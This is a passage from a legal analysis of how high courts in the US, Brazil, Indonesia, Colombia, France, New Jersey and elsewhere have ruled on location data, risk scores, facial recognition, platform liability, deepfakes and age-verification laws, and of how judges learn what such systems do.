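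Only Justice Clarence Thomas joined this part of the dissent. Justice Amy Coney Barrett accepted both *Carpenter* and the decision to hear the case, but agreed with Alito that Chatrie had no reasonable expectation of privacy in public movements he had voluntarily disclosed. Alito added that legislatures are mainly responsible for regulating new police methods.

### Why the rule reaches other large databases

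The holding covers only the location of mobile phones. The reasoning extends further because the majority focused on what police could find in the whole database, however little they took from it. Most searches that start with a crime and no suspect raise the same concern. With a keyword warrant, for example, police ask a search engine company who looked up a victim's address before a murder. Users type their searches into a company's website voluntarily, which used to be enough for the police to win. After *Chatrie*, a defendant can argue that using a search engine is an ordinary use of a phone.

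Alito raised the same possibility as a criticism, asking whether police now need a warrant for someone's Amazon purchases or Venmo payments. Bank records are the hardest case for the majority. They can reveal a person's doctor, church and political donations, and few people can live without an account, yet they remain unprotected under *Miller*. Kagan distinguished them as less revealing, but that argument was more convincing in 1976, when *Miller* was decided, than it is now.

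Carpenter v. United States concerned data that police had compelled a company to hand over, so it does not settle whether they may buy similar data from a commercial broker. Its rule also applies only when police obtain data. Officers who link records they already hold, as in Hesse, generally do not conduct a new search under American law, however much the software reveals. A defendant who wants to challenge a score or a face match made from government files therefore usually has to rely on due process.

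### A secret risk score at sentencing

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court, which has the last word on state law, considered a computer-generated risk score that a judge had seen before sentencing Eric Loomis. Prosecutors said Loomis had driven the car in a 2013 drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. A report for the judge included results from COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely people are to commit further crimes by comparing their answers and criminal records with data on other offenders. It rated Loomis high risk on all three of its scales. The judge mentioned the rating when ruling out probation and sentenced him to six years in prison, followed by five years of supervision.

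The company that sells COMPAS treats its method as a trade secret, so neither Loomis nor the judge knew how the program weighted each factor. Loomis argued that this violated his right to be sentenced on accurate information. The justices replied that he could check his own answers and criminal record for mistakes. A defendant can therefore object if the program counted five arrests instead of three, but cannot argue that it gives arrests too much weight.

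Loomis also argued that the score described a group and not him, and that it unfairly took account of his sex. The justices agreed that a score based only on group data would be a problem if it decided the sentence, but the sentencing judge had considered other facts too. They allowed the use of sex because men and women reoffend at different rates, so ignoring it would make the estimates less accurate.

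The justices upheld the sentence but limited how judges may use such scores. A score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and the judge must give other reasons that support the sentence on their own. Any report with a COMPAS score must also warn the judge about the following:

- The company keeps its method secret.
- The program compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet completed a study to check its results on Wisconsin's population.
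- Some studies suggest that it may wrongly rate a disproportionate number of minority offenders as high risk.
- The state must keep monitoring and adjusting the program as populations change.
- Its makers designed it to help prison authorities with decisions such as treatment and parole, not for sentencing.

A judge who reads the warnings learns to be careful with the score, but not whether to adjust it up or down, or by how much. The limits are also hard to enforce, because a judge can list the score beside other reasons and say that it made no difference. The judge who sentenced Loomis said afterwards that the sentence would have been the same without it. Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but complained that the court did not understand COMPAS well enough, and would have let the company that makes COMPAS file a brief. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

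### Face matching and the right to see how police used it

Ten years later, the New Jersey Supreme Court, which has the final say on that state's law, considered secrecy about a facial recognition tool that had only given police a lead. On 5 June 2021 someone shot Ahmad McPherson dead on a street in Jersey City. An informant who had not seen the shooting watched footage from a camera about two blocks from the scene and recognised two men, one of whom he knew as "Fat Daddy". He also gave police their Instagram names. An officer ran Fat Daddy's profile picture through the software, which returned several possible matches, including Tybear Miles. The informant then identified Miles from a mugshot.

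Miles's sister and former girlfriend recognised him in footage taken about ninety minutes before the shooting. No witness identified him as the killer, and someone at the scene had handed police a note giving the killer's surname as Collins. Prosecutors charged Miles with murder and said they would not use the face match at trial. They gave the defence results from two searches. In one, Miles ranked eighth out of ten, and in the other, the top five results were all pictures of him. The state police could find no record of any search.

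In *State v. Tybear Miles*, the trial judge ordered prosecutors to hand over 13 items of information about facial recognition. The list came from *State v. Arteaga* (2023), in which a New Jersey appeals court had granted exactly what one robbery defendant requested with an expert's help. On 24 June 2026, the seven justices of the New Jersey Supreme Court unanimously refused to treat it as a standard list. They replaced it with two categories, one for information that identifies the facial recognition tools and one for information on how the police used them. Disclosing anything the maker keeps as a trade secret needs separate justification.

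| Items on the *Arteaga* list | After *Miles* |
|---|---|
| Name, maker and version of the software; the analyst's report; the analyst's training | Prosecutors must disclose |
| Results in federal accuracy tests; edited copies of the photograph; what the scores mean | Prosecutors must disclose |
| Original photograph | Prosecutors must disclose |
| Matched photograph; full list of candidates | Already partly disclosed |
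| Error rates; details of the database | Publicly available error rates and information on the database |
| Source code | Only if the defendant shows a particular need |
| Facial measurements that the software uses | Not placed in either category; the source-code rule applies if they are a trade secret |

The justices took the rule on trade secrets from a 2021 appeals court ruling on DNA software. Prosecutors must first show a good reason for secrecy. The defendant must then show a particular need, which depends partly on how specific the request is, whether an expert supports it and whether a confidentiality order could protect the maker. Miles had not shown such a need. His lawyer told the justices that he did not know how helpful the source code would be.

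Prosecutors argued that the software had been only an investigative tool and that the informant would have led police to Miles anyway. The justices held that Miles could still use the information to question the identifications, criticise the investigation and point to other suspects. The list ranked him eighth, behind seven faces that resembled the profile picture more closely, and a jury might want to know if police never looked into those seven people.

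Miles will learn more about the lead in the case than Loomis learned about his risk score, even though the score went to the sentencing judge and the jury may never hear of the lead. This is partly because New Jersey requires prosecutors to open most of their file to the defence. The two defendants also asked for different things. Miles can use a candidate list without understanding the software, but Loomis needed the program's weights, and the New Jersey justices might also have withheld those without proof of a particular need.

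Coverage described the ruling as broader than it is. *New Jersey Supreme Court orders disclosure of police facial recognition use* (Knapp, 2026) reported that criminal defendants are entitled to information about police use of the technology. *New Jersey Court Rules State Must Disclose Facial Recognition Use* (2026), from EPIC, a privacy group that had filed a brief in the case, reported that prosecutors must disclose any use of it. The New Jersey Supreme Court based its order on the facts of Miles's case and wrote that such basic information would be the minimum "in most cases". A prosecutor could still argue that the rule does not cover a search that produced no useful lead, and trial judges will have to decide that question in later cases, if the defence learns that police ran the search.

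## Rulings that fill gaps in legislation and rulings that strike AI laws down

In the cases so far, judges have mostly decided what a public authority may do with a system it already has. Apex courts also make rules for private companies, election candidates and other judges. In Brazil, Indonesia and Colombia, they have written rules where legislators had left gaps. In France and the United States, judges have relied on freedom of expression to rule against laws, so a constitutional ruling can leave a country with less regulation.

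### Brazil's liability rules for platforms

Article 19 of Brazil's 2014 internet law, the Marco Civil, usually let people harmed by a user's post claim damages from the platform only if it had disobeyed a court order to remove the post. For leaked nude images, a separate article required only a notice from the victim.

Two minor disputes brought the shield before the Supremo Tribunal Federal (Supreme Federal Court), Brazil's highest court. In one, someone created a fake Facebook profile in the name of a person who had no account and used it to insult others. Facebook left the profile up after a complaint through its reporting tool and deleted it only when a court ordered it to. In the other, users of Orkut, a now-closed social network, formed a group to mock a teacher.

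On 26 June 2025, by eight votes to three, the justices held article 19 partly unconstitutional. According to the Supremo Tribunal Federal's *Responsabilidade de plataformas digitais por conteúdo de terceiros* (2025), the article gave too little protection to fundamental rights and democracy. Judges usually find a violation because the state has done too much, not too little. The justices narrowed the article's liability shield and wrote replacement rules, which apply until Congress passes a new law.

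The table uses the June 2026 wording of the rules, which Justice Dias Toffoli set out in *Proposta consolidada* after the court considered 13 requests for clarification.

| Content | When the platform is liable |
|---|---|
| Most crimes and unlawful acts, and accounts reported as fake | If it leaves them up after a notice, unless it shows reasonable doubt that they are unlawful |
| Defamation and other wrongs against a person's honour | If it disobeys a court order |
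| Unlawful content in paid advertisements or promoted posts, or spread by artificial means | Even without a notice, unless it proves that it acted diligently and within a reasonable time |
| Grave crimes on a closed list, such as terrorism, child abuse and attacks on democracy, in mass circulation | If it fails to remove them at once, but only where its precautions were inadequate overall |
| Private messages, personal emails and closed video meetings | If it disobeys a court order |

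Suppose someone uses AI to make a video in which a well-known doctor recommends a useless diabetes cure. If the seller pays to promote the video, the law presumes that the platform is at fault. If users share it without payment, the platform is liable to a patient only if it ignores a notice. The doctor probably still needs a court order, because the complaint is about a damaged reputation. Once a judge has found a post defamatory, every social network must remove identical copies when notified, but a video generator can easily produce altered versions.

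The 2025 text also presumed platforms responsible for illegal content that spread through an "artificial distribution network (chatbot or robots)". This wording did not distinguish programs that answer questions from networks of fake accounts that push posts. The 2026 text refers instead to artificial mechanisms of "inorganic dissemination". According to the law firm Trench Rossi Watanabe in *Brazilian Supreme Court refines its decision on application providers' liability* (2026), the justices wanted to avoid suggesting that automation is itself unlawful. The rules cover harm from content that third parties generate, which leaves open who is liable for what a company's own chatbot writes.

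Platforms have a reason to delete doubtful posts if they are liable only for leaving unlawful ones up. Under the rules on grave crimes, a platform that deletes a post owes no compensation even if a court later restores it. The reasonable-doubt defence, which the justices added in 2026, reduces this pressure for other content. But as Trench Rossi Watanabe notes, the justices did not settle what a valid notice must contain or how quickly a platform must respond.

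The justices declared the ruling final on 17 June 2026, and it applies to conduct from 5 August 2025. They also appealed to Congress in the ruling to pass a law that fixes the defects. Courthouse News' *Brazil gives data agency power to enforce Supreme Court's Big Tech ruling* reports that two presidential decrees in May 2026 turned the ruling into administrative rules and gave the data protection authority a central role in enforcing them, while Congress remained stalled. The country's internet steering committee, in CGI.br's *Nota pública sobre os Decretos nos 12.975/2026 e 12.976/2026*, says that the court's debate was broad partly because Congress had failed to pass a platform law. It adds that the ruling then left a legal gap that called for new rules.

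### Brazil's unwritten law on automation

Brazil's 1988 constitution guarantees workers protection from automation, "as provided by law". Congress never passed the law, and the Prosecutor General sued over the omission, using a procedure designed for such cases. The Senate replied that automation was hard to regulate across so many occupations and that senators had proposed several bills. The Chamber of Deputies listed 15 bills, the earliest from 1988, which supported the Prosecutor General's case more than its own. The government's chief lawyer argued that judges could not set Congress a deadline without breaching the separation of powers.

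In October 2025, in *Ação Direta de Inconstitucionalidade por Omissão 73* (2025), the justices of Brazil's Supremo Tribunal Federal unanimously found an unconstitutional omission and gave Congress 24 months, until about October 2027, to end it. They conceded that the constitutional clause might look obsolete, but held that it binds Congress until it is repealed.

The court has settled that Congress is in breach, but has left the content of the protection almost entirely open. The justices wrote that it cannot mean limits on technological progress, and mentioned training and a stronger safety net against unemployment as possible responses. They set no interim rules, so a clerk replaced by software cannot yet claim anything under the clause. If Congress misses the deadline, the court will have a harder task than it had with platforms. In 2019, after finding that Congress had wrongly failed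 to criminalise homophobia, it applied the existing law on racism until Congress acted. No existing statute on automation offers a similar model.

### Candidates' photographs in Indonesia

Generative AI first played a large part in Indonesian politics in the 2024 elections, when candidates used it to remake their public image. Gugum Ridho Putra, a lawyer suing as a voter, took the issue to the Constitutional Court, which has the final word on whether statutes are constitutional. The election law defines campaigning partly through a candidate's "self-image", and Putra asked the court to exclude heavily manipulated pictures and voices from that phrase.

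The judges agreed about pictures. Under the Constitutional Court of Indonesia's *Summary of Decision for Case Number 166/PUU-XXI/2023* (2025), the phrase is constitutional only if it means original and recent photos or images that have not been "excessively edited/manipulated" with AI. The judges relied on the constitutional guarantee of honest elections and the right to obtain information. They reasoned that a flattering false picture can win support that a true one would not.

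Putra had also asked for a rule that candidates must at least label altered material. The judges refused because that would mean formulating a new norm, and suggested that lawmakers consider it when they revise the election law. This distinction is hard to defend, because their reading of "self-image" had already created a ban that parliament had not written, and a duty to label is milder than a ban.

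The ruling is final, but the judges did not say how much editing is excessive, so election officials must work out what it means. A candidate who has a retoucher take twenty years off a photo by hand seems to escape the rule, although voters are equally misled. The ruling does not cover voices, which Putra had wanted it to include, or fake videos made by an opponent. The court issued it on 2 January 2025, too late for the 2024 elections that had shown the problem.

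### A Colombian judge and ChatGPT

Before Colombia's Constitutional Court ordered the release of a health app's source code in 2025, it had already made rules for judges who use chatbots. Those rules came from a case about an autistic boy whose health insurer charged fees for his treatment. His mother, who lived in extreme poverty, won before a municipal judge. In January 2023 a second judge upheld the result in a judgment that included answers from ChatGPT 3.5.

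The Constitutional Court selected the case for review because it was unsure whether a judge or a program had decided it. In *Sentencia T-323 de 2024* (2024), three of its judges found no breach of due process. The appeal judge had identified the applicable law and precedent and resolved the case before questioning ChatGPT. The judge had also kept the boy's personal and medical data out of the questions, but had not fully met the requirements of transparency and responsibility.

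The order of the steps is fairly weak evidence, because a judge can arrange the paragraphs of a judgment in any order. But the case against the judge was also weak, because the municipal court had already reached the same result. A case would be harder if the chatbot's answer differed from the earlier ruling.

The three judges then went well beyond the dispute. They listed twelve principles that court staff must apply when they use AI, including verification, human control and the rule that AI must not replace human reasoning. They also ordered the judicial council (Consejo Superior de la Judicatura), which administers the courts, to issue guidelines within four months. The council sent the judgment to judges across the country in September 2024 (*Circular PCSJC24-37*, 2024). The finding on due process is final, but the guidelines are administrative rules that the council can revise as the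 tools change.

The Colombian judges were regulating their own profession, whose work they understand, and a rule on chatbots there intrudes little on parliament's power. Brazil's justices had to decide how to divide the burden of illegal posts among companies, users and victims. The complaint that judges are legislating is therefore much stronger against the platform ruling.

### Ranked feeds as expression in the United States

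In Brazil, constitutional rights gave judges a reason to increase platforms' duties. In the United States, the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech, has tended to limit such duties because it also protects companies' speech. In 2021 Florida and Texas passed laws that restricted how large platforms could remove or rank users' posts. Supporters of the laws accused the platforms of suppressing conservative views. NetChoice, a trade association of technology companies, challenged both laws.

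In *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), all nine U.S. Supreme Court justices agreed to send the cases back to the lower courts. NetChoice had challenged the laws as a whole, so it had to show that their unconstitutional applications substantially outweighed their constitutional ones. The lower courts had looked mainly at services like Facebook's main feed and had hardly considered whether the laws also covered direct messages or payment apps. The Court finally decided only that this analysis was inadequate, and it neither upheld nor struck down either law.

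In her majority opinion, Justice Elena Kagan nevertheless told the lower courts how to treat the feeds. She wrote that when platforms use their own standards to choose and order other people's posts, "they are making expressive choices", much as a newspaper editor does, and that a state may not override those choices merely because it prefers a different balance of views. Hogan Lovells' *Online speech showdown* presents this analysis as part of the holding. Justice Samuel Alito called it non-binding in a separate opinion that Justices Clarence Thomas and Neil Gorsuch joined. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson also declined to join the analysis of the feeds, as The Nation (2024) noted. The analysis therefore had five votes, and a lower court would be unwise to ignore it.

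The five-justice majority's ruling covers fewer algorithms than it may seem to, because it did not address feeds that respond only to what users do online, without applying any content standards. *In NetChoice Cases, Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class* (McBrien, 2024), written for the privacy group EPIC, concludes that only ranking that enforces a platform's guidelines clearly counts as expression, and that companies will have to prove that other ranking does too.

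Justice Amy Coney Barrett, whose vote the majority needed, wrote that if people decide to remove posts on some subject and write a program to find them, the program "would simply implement human beings' inherently expressive choice", as quoted by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy. She was less sure that this was true of an algorithm that shows each user whatever it predicts they will like. She also raised the case of a company that tells an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and leaves the tool to decide what is hateful. Alito asked whether decisions that even a program's makers cannot explain are as expressive as human ones.

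If judges adopt these doubts, a company's constitutional protection will shrink as it delegates more to AI. A state would then have more room to regulate a feed that a model runs with little instruction than one that follows an editor's detailed policy. A company could argue that choosing a model and writing its instructions are human choices too. That argument is stronger when the instructions run to two pages than when they are a single word, so the outcome may depend on records of how the company set up its system.

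### California's deepfake laws

The best-known American rulings on deepfakes, realistic fake images, audio or video made with AI, come from a trial court. A 2024 California law let people sue over deceptive AI-altered election material and required a label on satire. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody campaign advertisement that imitated Kamala Harris's voice, challenged the law. In October 2024 Judge John Mendez, of the federal district court in Sacramento, blocked most of it while the case continued, partly because the required label would have filled the screen in Kohls's video.

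Mendez struck the law down in August 2025 as a violation of free speech. He also struck down a companion law, which required large platforms to block or label such material, because federal law protects platforms from liability for users' posts and overrides state law. Congress could change that federal law with an ordinary statute, but it could not undo the free speech ruling that way. Both rulings come from a single judge, whose reasoning does not bind other courts.

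In applying the same freedom, Indonesia's judges protected the voter's interest in receiving true information, while Mendez protected the speaker's interest in mocking a candidate. The two results conflict less than they appear to, because the Indonesian ruling limits what candidates publish about themselves, while California's law mainly limited what others published about them. A ban on candidates' own misleading portraits would still be hard to defend in an American court, since the First Amendment protects many false statements.

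### Age checks in Texas

In June 2025 the US Supreme Court voted six to three in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* to uphold a Texas law that makes pornographic websites verify their visitors' ages. The majority reasoned that a state may keep such material from children and that the burden on adults who must prove their age is incidental. It therefore applied a less demanding test than it uses for laws that target speech because of its content.

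Texas then went much further. Its App Store Accountability Act of 2025 requires app stores to verify every user's age and bars people under 18 from downloading most apps without a parent's consent, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court lets Texas restrict minors' access to app stores* (2026). Pornography is a small part of what the law covers, and a 17-year-old would need permission to install a news app or an AI chatbot.

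Federal trial judge Robert Pitman blocked the act on 23 December 2025, ruling that it probably violated the First Amendment, according to CCIA (2026), a technology trade association and one of the plaintiffs. In June 2026 the federal appeals court in New Orleans lifted the block, finding that Texas was likely to win its appeal (Law360's *5th Circ. Unblocks Texas App Age-Check Law During Appeal*). The appeals judges treated what app stores do as purely commercial speech, according to Washington Legal Foundation's *Computer & Communications Industry Ass'n v. Paxton* (2026). American courts protect commercial speech less than political or artistic speech. The foundation, which supported the challengers, says the judges got this wrong.

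CCIA and a Texas students' group asked the US Supreme Court to restore the block. On 6 July 2026 the Court refused both requests, in *Computer & Communications Indus. Assn. v. Paxton* (2026) and *SEAT v. Paxton* (2026). Each order is a single sentence without reasons. The orders let Texas enforce the act while the lawsuits continue, but they do not decide whether it is constitutional. CCIA expected an expedited hearing in August.

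An order without reasons gives lower courts little guidance, but its practical effects are considerable. App stores have to build age checks for a whole state, and teenagers immediately lose access. If the challengers eventually win, the app stores will have collected proof of age from millions of adults under an unconstitutional law.

### France's ban on social networks for under-15s

In the summer of 2026 the French parliament barred children under 15 from social networks. Two groups of deputies referred the law to the Constitutional Council on 23 and 24 July, before it took effect, and the Council published its ruling on 14 August.

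In the Conseil constitutionnel's *Décision n° 2026-911 DC* (2026), the judges accepted parliament's aims, agreeing that some features of social networks expose young children to addiction, isolation, pornography, harassment and fraud, and that protecting children from these can justify limiting their access. But access to online services is part of freedom of expression, so the ban had to be suitable, necessary and proportionate. The judges found on two grounds that it was none of these.

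First, the ban covered any platform where users can connect, share content and discover other people, whatever its features or safeguards. Its narrow exceptions were mainly for online encyclopaedias, educational or scientific directories and open-source software projects. The ban could therefore reach hobby forums, messaging apps, multiplayer games and networks linked to school activities, where nobody had established a risk to children.

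Second, the ban applied the same rule to every child under 15, regardless of age, maturity or family situation, and whether they used a chess forum or a video app. Parents could not lift it or allow particular services.

The judges also objected on privacy grounds. A ban on children forces everyone, including adults, to prove their age before entering. Parliament had set no conditions or limits on these checks, so the law lacked the legal safeguards that the right to private life requires. The Council had found a similar gap in the 2025 law on intelligence algorithms.

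This part of the law is void, and no appeal is possible. The judges did not examine the other articles. Parliament may still try a narrower ban, and the court's reasons give a fairly clear outline of one. Parliament could target services with features that it can show to be harmful, such as an endless feed of algorithmic recommendations, give parents a say, and specify who checks ages and what happens to the data.

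The Texas act would meet only some of these demands. It leaves the decision to parents, which the French ban did not, but it covers most apps regardless of risk and requires every adult to undergo an age check. American judges have so far treated that check as an incidental burden, whereas in France it was enough to make a law unconstitutional until parliament regulates the check.

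## How judges learn what a system does

France's Constitutional Council had about three weeks to decide whether a ban on social networks for under-15s went too far. The judges had no time to study how hobby forums affect children. They found that nobody had established a risk from those forums and counted that against the law. Other courts also have no laboratories and rarely employ engineers, so they know about a system only what other people tell them. Procedural rules limit who may inform them and on what subjects.

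### What the parties put before the court

A criminal trial usually produces the fullest record. In *Chatrie*, the US Supreme Court knew how many phone users Google had reported at each step because lawyers had already contested the warrant before a trial judge. Judges who review a policy or statute directly mostly get written statements, and the most important ones often come from the authority that runs the system.

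Holgate and Farbey, the High Court judges who upheld London's live facial recognition policy, asked for a summary of the evidence on false alerts, which one of the police's barristers drafted. They learned about the laboratory test of the software from a police director's statement. The claimants submitted three reports by Martin Utley, the professor who had estimated how much of London the cameras could cover, and five witness statements by Silkie Carlo, a campaigner who has monitored the cameras since 2017. The judges disregarded most of Carlo's evidence as opinion, which only an expert witness may give. English courts admit expert evidence only if they reasonably need it to resolve the case, and in a judicial review they decide only points of law. The claimants had argued that the policy left officers too much discretion, so evidence about its effects on Londoners carried little weight.

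The claimants' argument about race suffered most from a lack of evidence. Their barrister said that loose rules on location might lead the police to put more cameras in areas where ethnic minorities live. The judges accepted that a discriminatory effect could make a policy arbitrary, so good evidence might have mattered a great deal. But they rejected the argument because they had heard "no developed or meaningful challenge". The court had a schedule of the force's deployments in 2023 and 2024, and a statistician at the Equality and Human Rights Commission had analysed eight months of deployment data. The claimants did not use either to build a discrimination case, and the judges would not build one for them. Page (2026) argues in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* that the judgment left significant questions unanswered because the claimants had framed their challenge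 narrowly.

### Outside briefs

American courts also accept briefs from people who are not parties to the case. Twelve organisations and individuals joined the Miles case on face matching, including New Jersey's attorney general and its association of police chiefs. The New Jersey Supreme Court found "important and helpful information" on how the technology works in two of the briefs. One was the New Jersey Office of the Public Defender's *Brief on Behalf of Amicus Curiae*, and the other, which EPIC filed with two other groups, was the *Proposed Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Privacy Information Center, Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2025).

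Two scientists also filed briefs. Michael King, an expert in biometrics, explained that these systems find similar faces and never strictly establish a match. Their scores do not measure statistical confidence in the usual sense, and police may set the threshold low so that the software always returns a full list. A list of ten candidates may therefore be only the ten most similar faces in the database. Gary Wells, a psychologist who studies eyewitnesses, added that a search cannot find the person police are looking for if the database has no photograph of him.

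The people who explain a technology to judges often have an interest in how they rule. EPIC campaigns for a ban on police use of facial recognition, and the outside groups that supported Miles also called the technology inherently error-prone. The justices relied on the general explanation of how such systems work but presented the claims about reliability as contentions. They left the reliability of the particular software to the trial court, where the parties can call experts. Prosecutors could also answer the outside briefs, and the State of New Jersey's *Appellant's Response to Amicus Brief* (2026) lists what they had already given the defence.

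That division suits the two kinds of fact. A brief can explain how face matching works in general, because the explanation is the same in every case and opponents can check it. But whether the software misidentified Tybear Miles depends on records and witnesses that only the trial court can examine.

### The Chaos Computer Club and the second Hesse complaint

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court can invite comments from outside experts and hold oral hearings, where judges question officials directly. At the hearing on the first Hesse complaint, the judges learned through such questions that nobody was labelling data as the law required. A second complaint now challenges Hesse's revised rules on police data analysis. In December 2024 the state lifted restrictions on using AI under those rules. According to the law's explanatory notes, AI should expand what the hessenDATA platform can do.

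*Stellungnahme des Chaos Computer Clubs an das Bundesverfassungsgericht zur automatisierten Datenanalyse* (2026) is the hackers' association's opinion for the court. In it, Kurz, Leibfarth and Marx argue that the law leaves the software almost undefined, so that both a simple search tool and a self-learning system whose workings nobody can follow would satisfy it. Settings, training, updates and the vendor's decisions determine which records the program links, how much weight it gives them and what score counts as a hit.

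The law also lets the head of the police authority order "essential changes" to the system, and Palantir staff working at the police maintain and update it. A judge who learned exactly how hessenDATA works today might therefore know little about next year's version. Records would not help much either, because the police must log who uses the system but need not log which personal data an analysis processed.

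Even a professional inspection has limits. In 2023 the Fraunhofer Institute SIT, a German research institute for IT security, examined the Palantir software that Bavaria had bought. The review, which cost 430,000 euros, covered one version at one time and did not estimate how often the software produces false hits. The report is not public. Hesse uses a different version, and as far as the public knows, nobody has inspected its source code. If a court appointed its own inspectors, their findings would also start to go out of date with the next update.

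The club has not inspected hessenDATA. It relies on press reports, Palantir's advertising and parliamentary papers, so its statements about what the software currently does are partly guesswork. Its comments on the law are more useful, because judges can check them without seeing the software. The law requires no independent evaluation, no regular reports to parliament and no record of which version was running on a given day. German judges assess a police power by what the law permits, so an engineer helps them most by explaining how much a vague phrase such as "automated data analysis" would allow.

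Kurz and colleagues also told the judges that, according to journalists, the police had responded to the 2023 judgment by hiding some results from officers while the platform kept processing the same data. The judges might not otherwise have learned this.

### When the government withholds the model

Judges have responded in opposite ways to missing information about a system. The Dutch judges who could not see SyRI's risk model counted the secrecy against the State. Wisconsin's justices accepted the secrecy of the COMPAS risk score but attached a warning to the score. India's Supreme Court treated missing figures on failed fingerprint checks as a reason to defer to parliament. None of these judges knew how well the system worked, so the result depended largely on who had to prove what. The government has a reason to disclose evidence if gaps count against it, but a reason to keep no records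 if they count against the claimants. The Dutch approach requires no technical skill from judges, though it could lead them to strike down a system that works well.

Spain's Supreme Court ordered the government to release the code of BOSCO, the program that checks claims for electricity discounts. *La transparencia algorítmica en la Administración Pública* (Tahirí Moreno, 2025) argues that the judgment rests on a mistake of fact. The judges accepted that nobody could verify whether the program had translated the law correctly without seeing its source code. Tahirí Moreno thinks they took this premise uncritically from Civio, the foundation that had sued. Like the lower courts, he thinks a household can expose an error by proving that it meets the legal rules, which leave no room for discretion. He adds that an official who compared the refusals with the applications would have noticed the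 errors quickly. In his view, the real failing was that the program refused people without giving reasons and without anyone looking at the result. He still welcomes the ruling as a precedent, and accepts that code may matter more for systems based on machine learning.

Tahirí Moreno is right about a single household, provided it knows the rules well enough to suspect an error. But Civio wanted to know whether the program made the same mistake in many cases. Without the code, an outsider could find that out only by checking many applications, which the ministry holds and which contain private data. The judges overstated the point when they treated the code as indispensable, but reading it was probably the only practical check open to Civio.

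If this was a mistake, it was partly due to how the evidence reached the judges. The government's expert evidence dealt with the security risks of releasing the code, and the appeals court faulted Civio for failing to rebut it. An assessment of the program's effects on applicants would have been more useful, but the ministry had never made one. Spain's data protection agency has since sanctioned the ministry for this, and for failing to guarantee human involvement or tell applicants that the decision was automated.

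### Kerr and Solove on who understands technology better

The legal scholars Orin Kerr and Daniel Solove disagreed about whether legislatures would do better than courts. Their dispute followed *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), in which the US Supreme Court ruled that police needed a warrant to point an infrared camera at a house. The camera was crude, but the majority wrote a rule for any sense-enhancing device "not in general use", including ones not yet invented. Kerr's *The Fourth Amendment and New Technologies* (2004) treated the ruling as typical of a popular view that courts should lead and legislatures follow when technology threatens privacy. Kerr argued that judges should be cautious while a technology is changing and let legislatures write most of the rules.

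His main reason was the poor quality of the information judges receive. In 2010, after some justices had struggled at a hearing to understand how pagers work, he quoted the passage again in The Volokh Conspiracy's *The Fourth Amendment, New Technologies, and the Case for Caution*: "The information environment of judicial rulemaking is usually poor." Judges work from a short factual record, narrow briefs and a short hearing, and they rely on metaphors whose accuracy they cannot check. They also cannot tell whether the facts in front of them are typical of the technology.

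Solove (2005) replied in *Fourth Amendment Codification and Professor Kerr's Misguided Call for Judicial Deference* that the average legislator understands technology no better than the average judge. Legislators also usually need a scandal or a disaster to prompt them to act. Police were widely using pen registers, which record the numbers dialled from a phone, by the 1960s. The Supreme Court ruled on them in 1979, and Congress regulated them only in 1986. By 2005 Congress had still not passed a statute on facial recognition or satellite tracking. Courts, by contrast, have to respond whenever a case raises the issue.

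In *United States v. Bach*, a federal trial judge misunderstood how internet companies carry out warrants for a customer's emails. Kerr explained the process in an outside brief, and a federal appeals court reversed the ruling in 2002. Kerr cited the case as evidence of judges' confusion, while Solove called it a "success story". The Miles case supports Solove, since the justices got a usable account of face matching from people who were not parties. But the method depends on someone being willing to write a brief. No one corrected the trial judge in *Bach* in time, and a lower court hearing a small case may never get outside help.

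According to Solove, Kerr objected that this compared real statutes with an idealised version of constitutional law. The objection is fair, because judges had left bank records and dialled numbers without constitutional protection, while Congress gave them at least some protection. Kerr's preference for legislatures also has limits. In *The Effect of Legislation on Fourth Amendment Protection*, Kerr (2017) argued that statutes are a poor guide to constitutional values and that judges should interpret the Fourth Amendment independently of them.

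Later cases support both Kerr and Solove. Kerr's account of poor information fits the Indian judges, who took the identity system's success rate from the agency that ran it. It also fits *Chatrie*, in which the justices ruled on a procedure that Google had already made obsolete. Solove's account of neglect fits Britain, where no statute deals specifically with police facial recognition, and Brazil, where Congress has passed no law to implement a 1988 constitutional clause on automation. The EU's detailed exceptions to its ban on live facial recognition show that legislators can write the kind of rules Kerr describes, but they usually neglect to, as Solove argues.

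### How legislatures find out

Legislators can hear any witness they like, without waiting for a lawsuit or for a system to exist. France's parliamentary intelligence committee examined the settings of several secret surveillance programs, while the Constitutional Council reviewed the law on them without seeing any. Members of Bavaria's parliament can put written questions to the government, which gave the cost of the Fraunhofer review in one of its answers. A legislature can also require officials to assess risks before they buy a system, or to introduce it in stages and measure the effects.

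Much of a legislature's knowledge comes from agencies it funds, and courts can use it too. NIST, the US government's standards institute, tests companies' face-matching algorithms, which no court could do for itself. New Jersey's justices ordered prosecutors to disclose how the software in the Miles case had performed in those tests. Similarly, the Court of Appeal could find fault with the risk assessment in South Wales only because a statute required the police to write one.

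Few figures measure legislators' technical capacity directly. Solove counted only five major changes that Congress made to electronic surveillance law between 1934 and 2001. Those affecting domestic surveillance came 34, 18 and 15 years apart. The last change, the USA PATRIOT Act, passed less than two months after the attacks of 11 September 2001. How often Congress acted is only indirect evidence of how well its members understood the technology.

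Congress had its own advisory body on technology, the Office of Technology Assessment, from the 1970s until 1995, when Congress stopped funding it. The office then had 143 staff and a budget of about $22 million. For more than two decades afterward, members had no dedicated body of comparable size, until the audit office of Congress set up a new technology assessment team in 2019.

Legislatures with expert staff can still be late in producing rules. EU legislators left much of the detail of the AI Act to technical standards, and delays in those standards were one reason the EU postponed the high-risk duties. Some legislators also choose not to find out what a system does. Hesse's parliament requires its police to use methods that are largely free of errors and discrimination, but it did not say how to measure this. Without evaluations or reports, its members have to rely on anecdotes about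 successful searches, as Kurz and colleagues point out.

### Questions that judges answer well and badly

Judges do best when they can find the answer in a document or in an official's reply to a question.

| Question | What a judge needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Does a rule limit whom police may look for? | The text of the law or policy | South Wales: the judges found the missing rule |
| Did the agency assess the risks first? | The assessment, or proof that there is none | Kenya: the judge ordered one |
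| Did people get notice before they lost money? | The notices and their dates | Michigan: the justices let people sue |
| Can anyone outside the agency check the system? | The agency's answer when asked | SyRI: the State refused, and lost |
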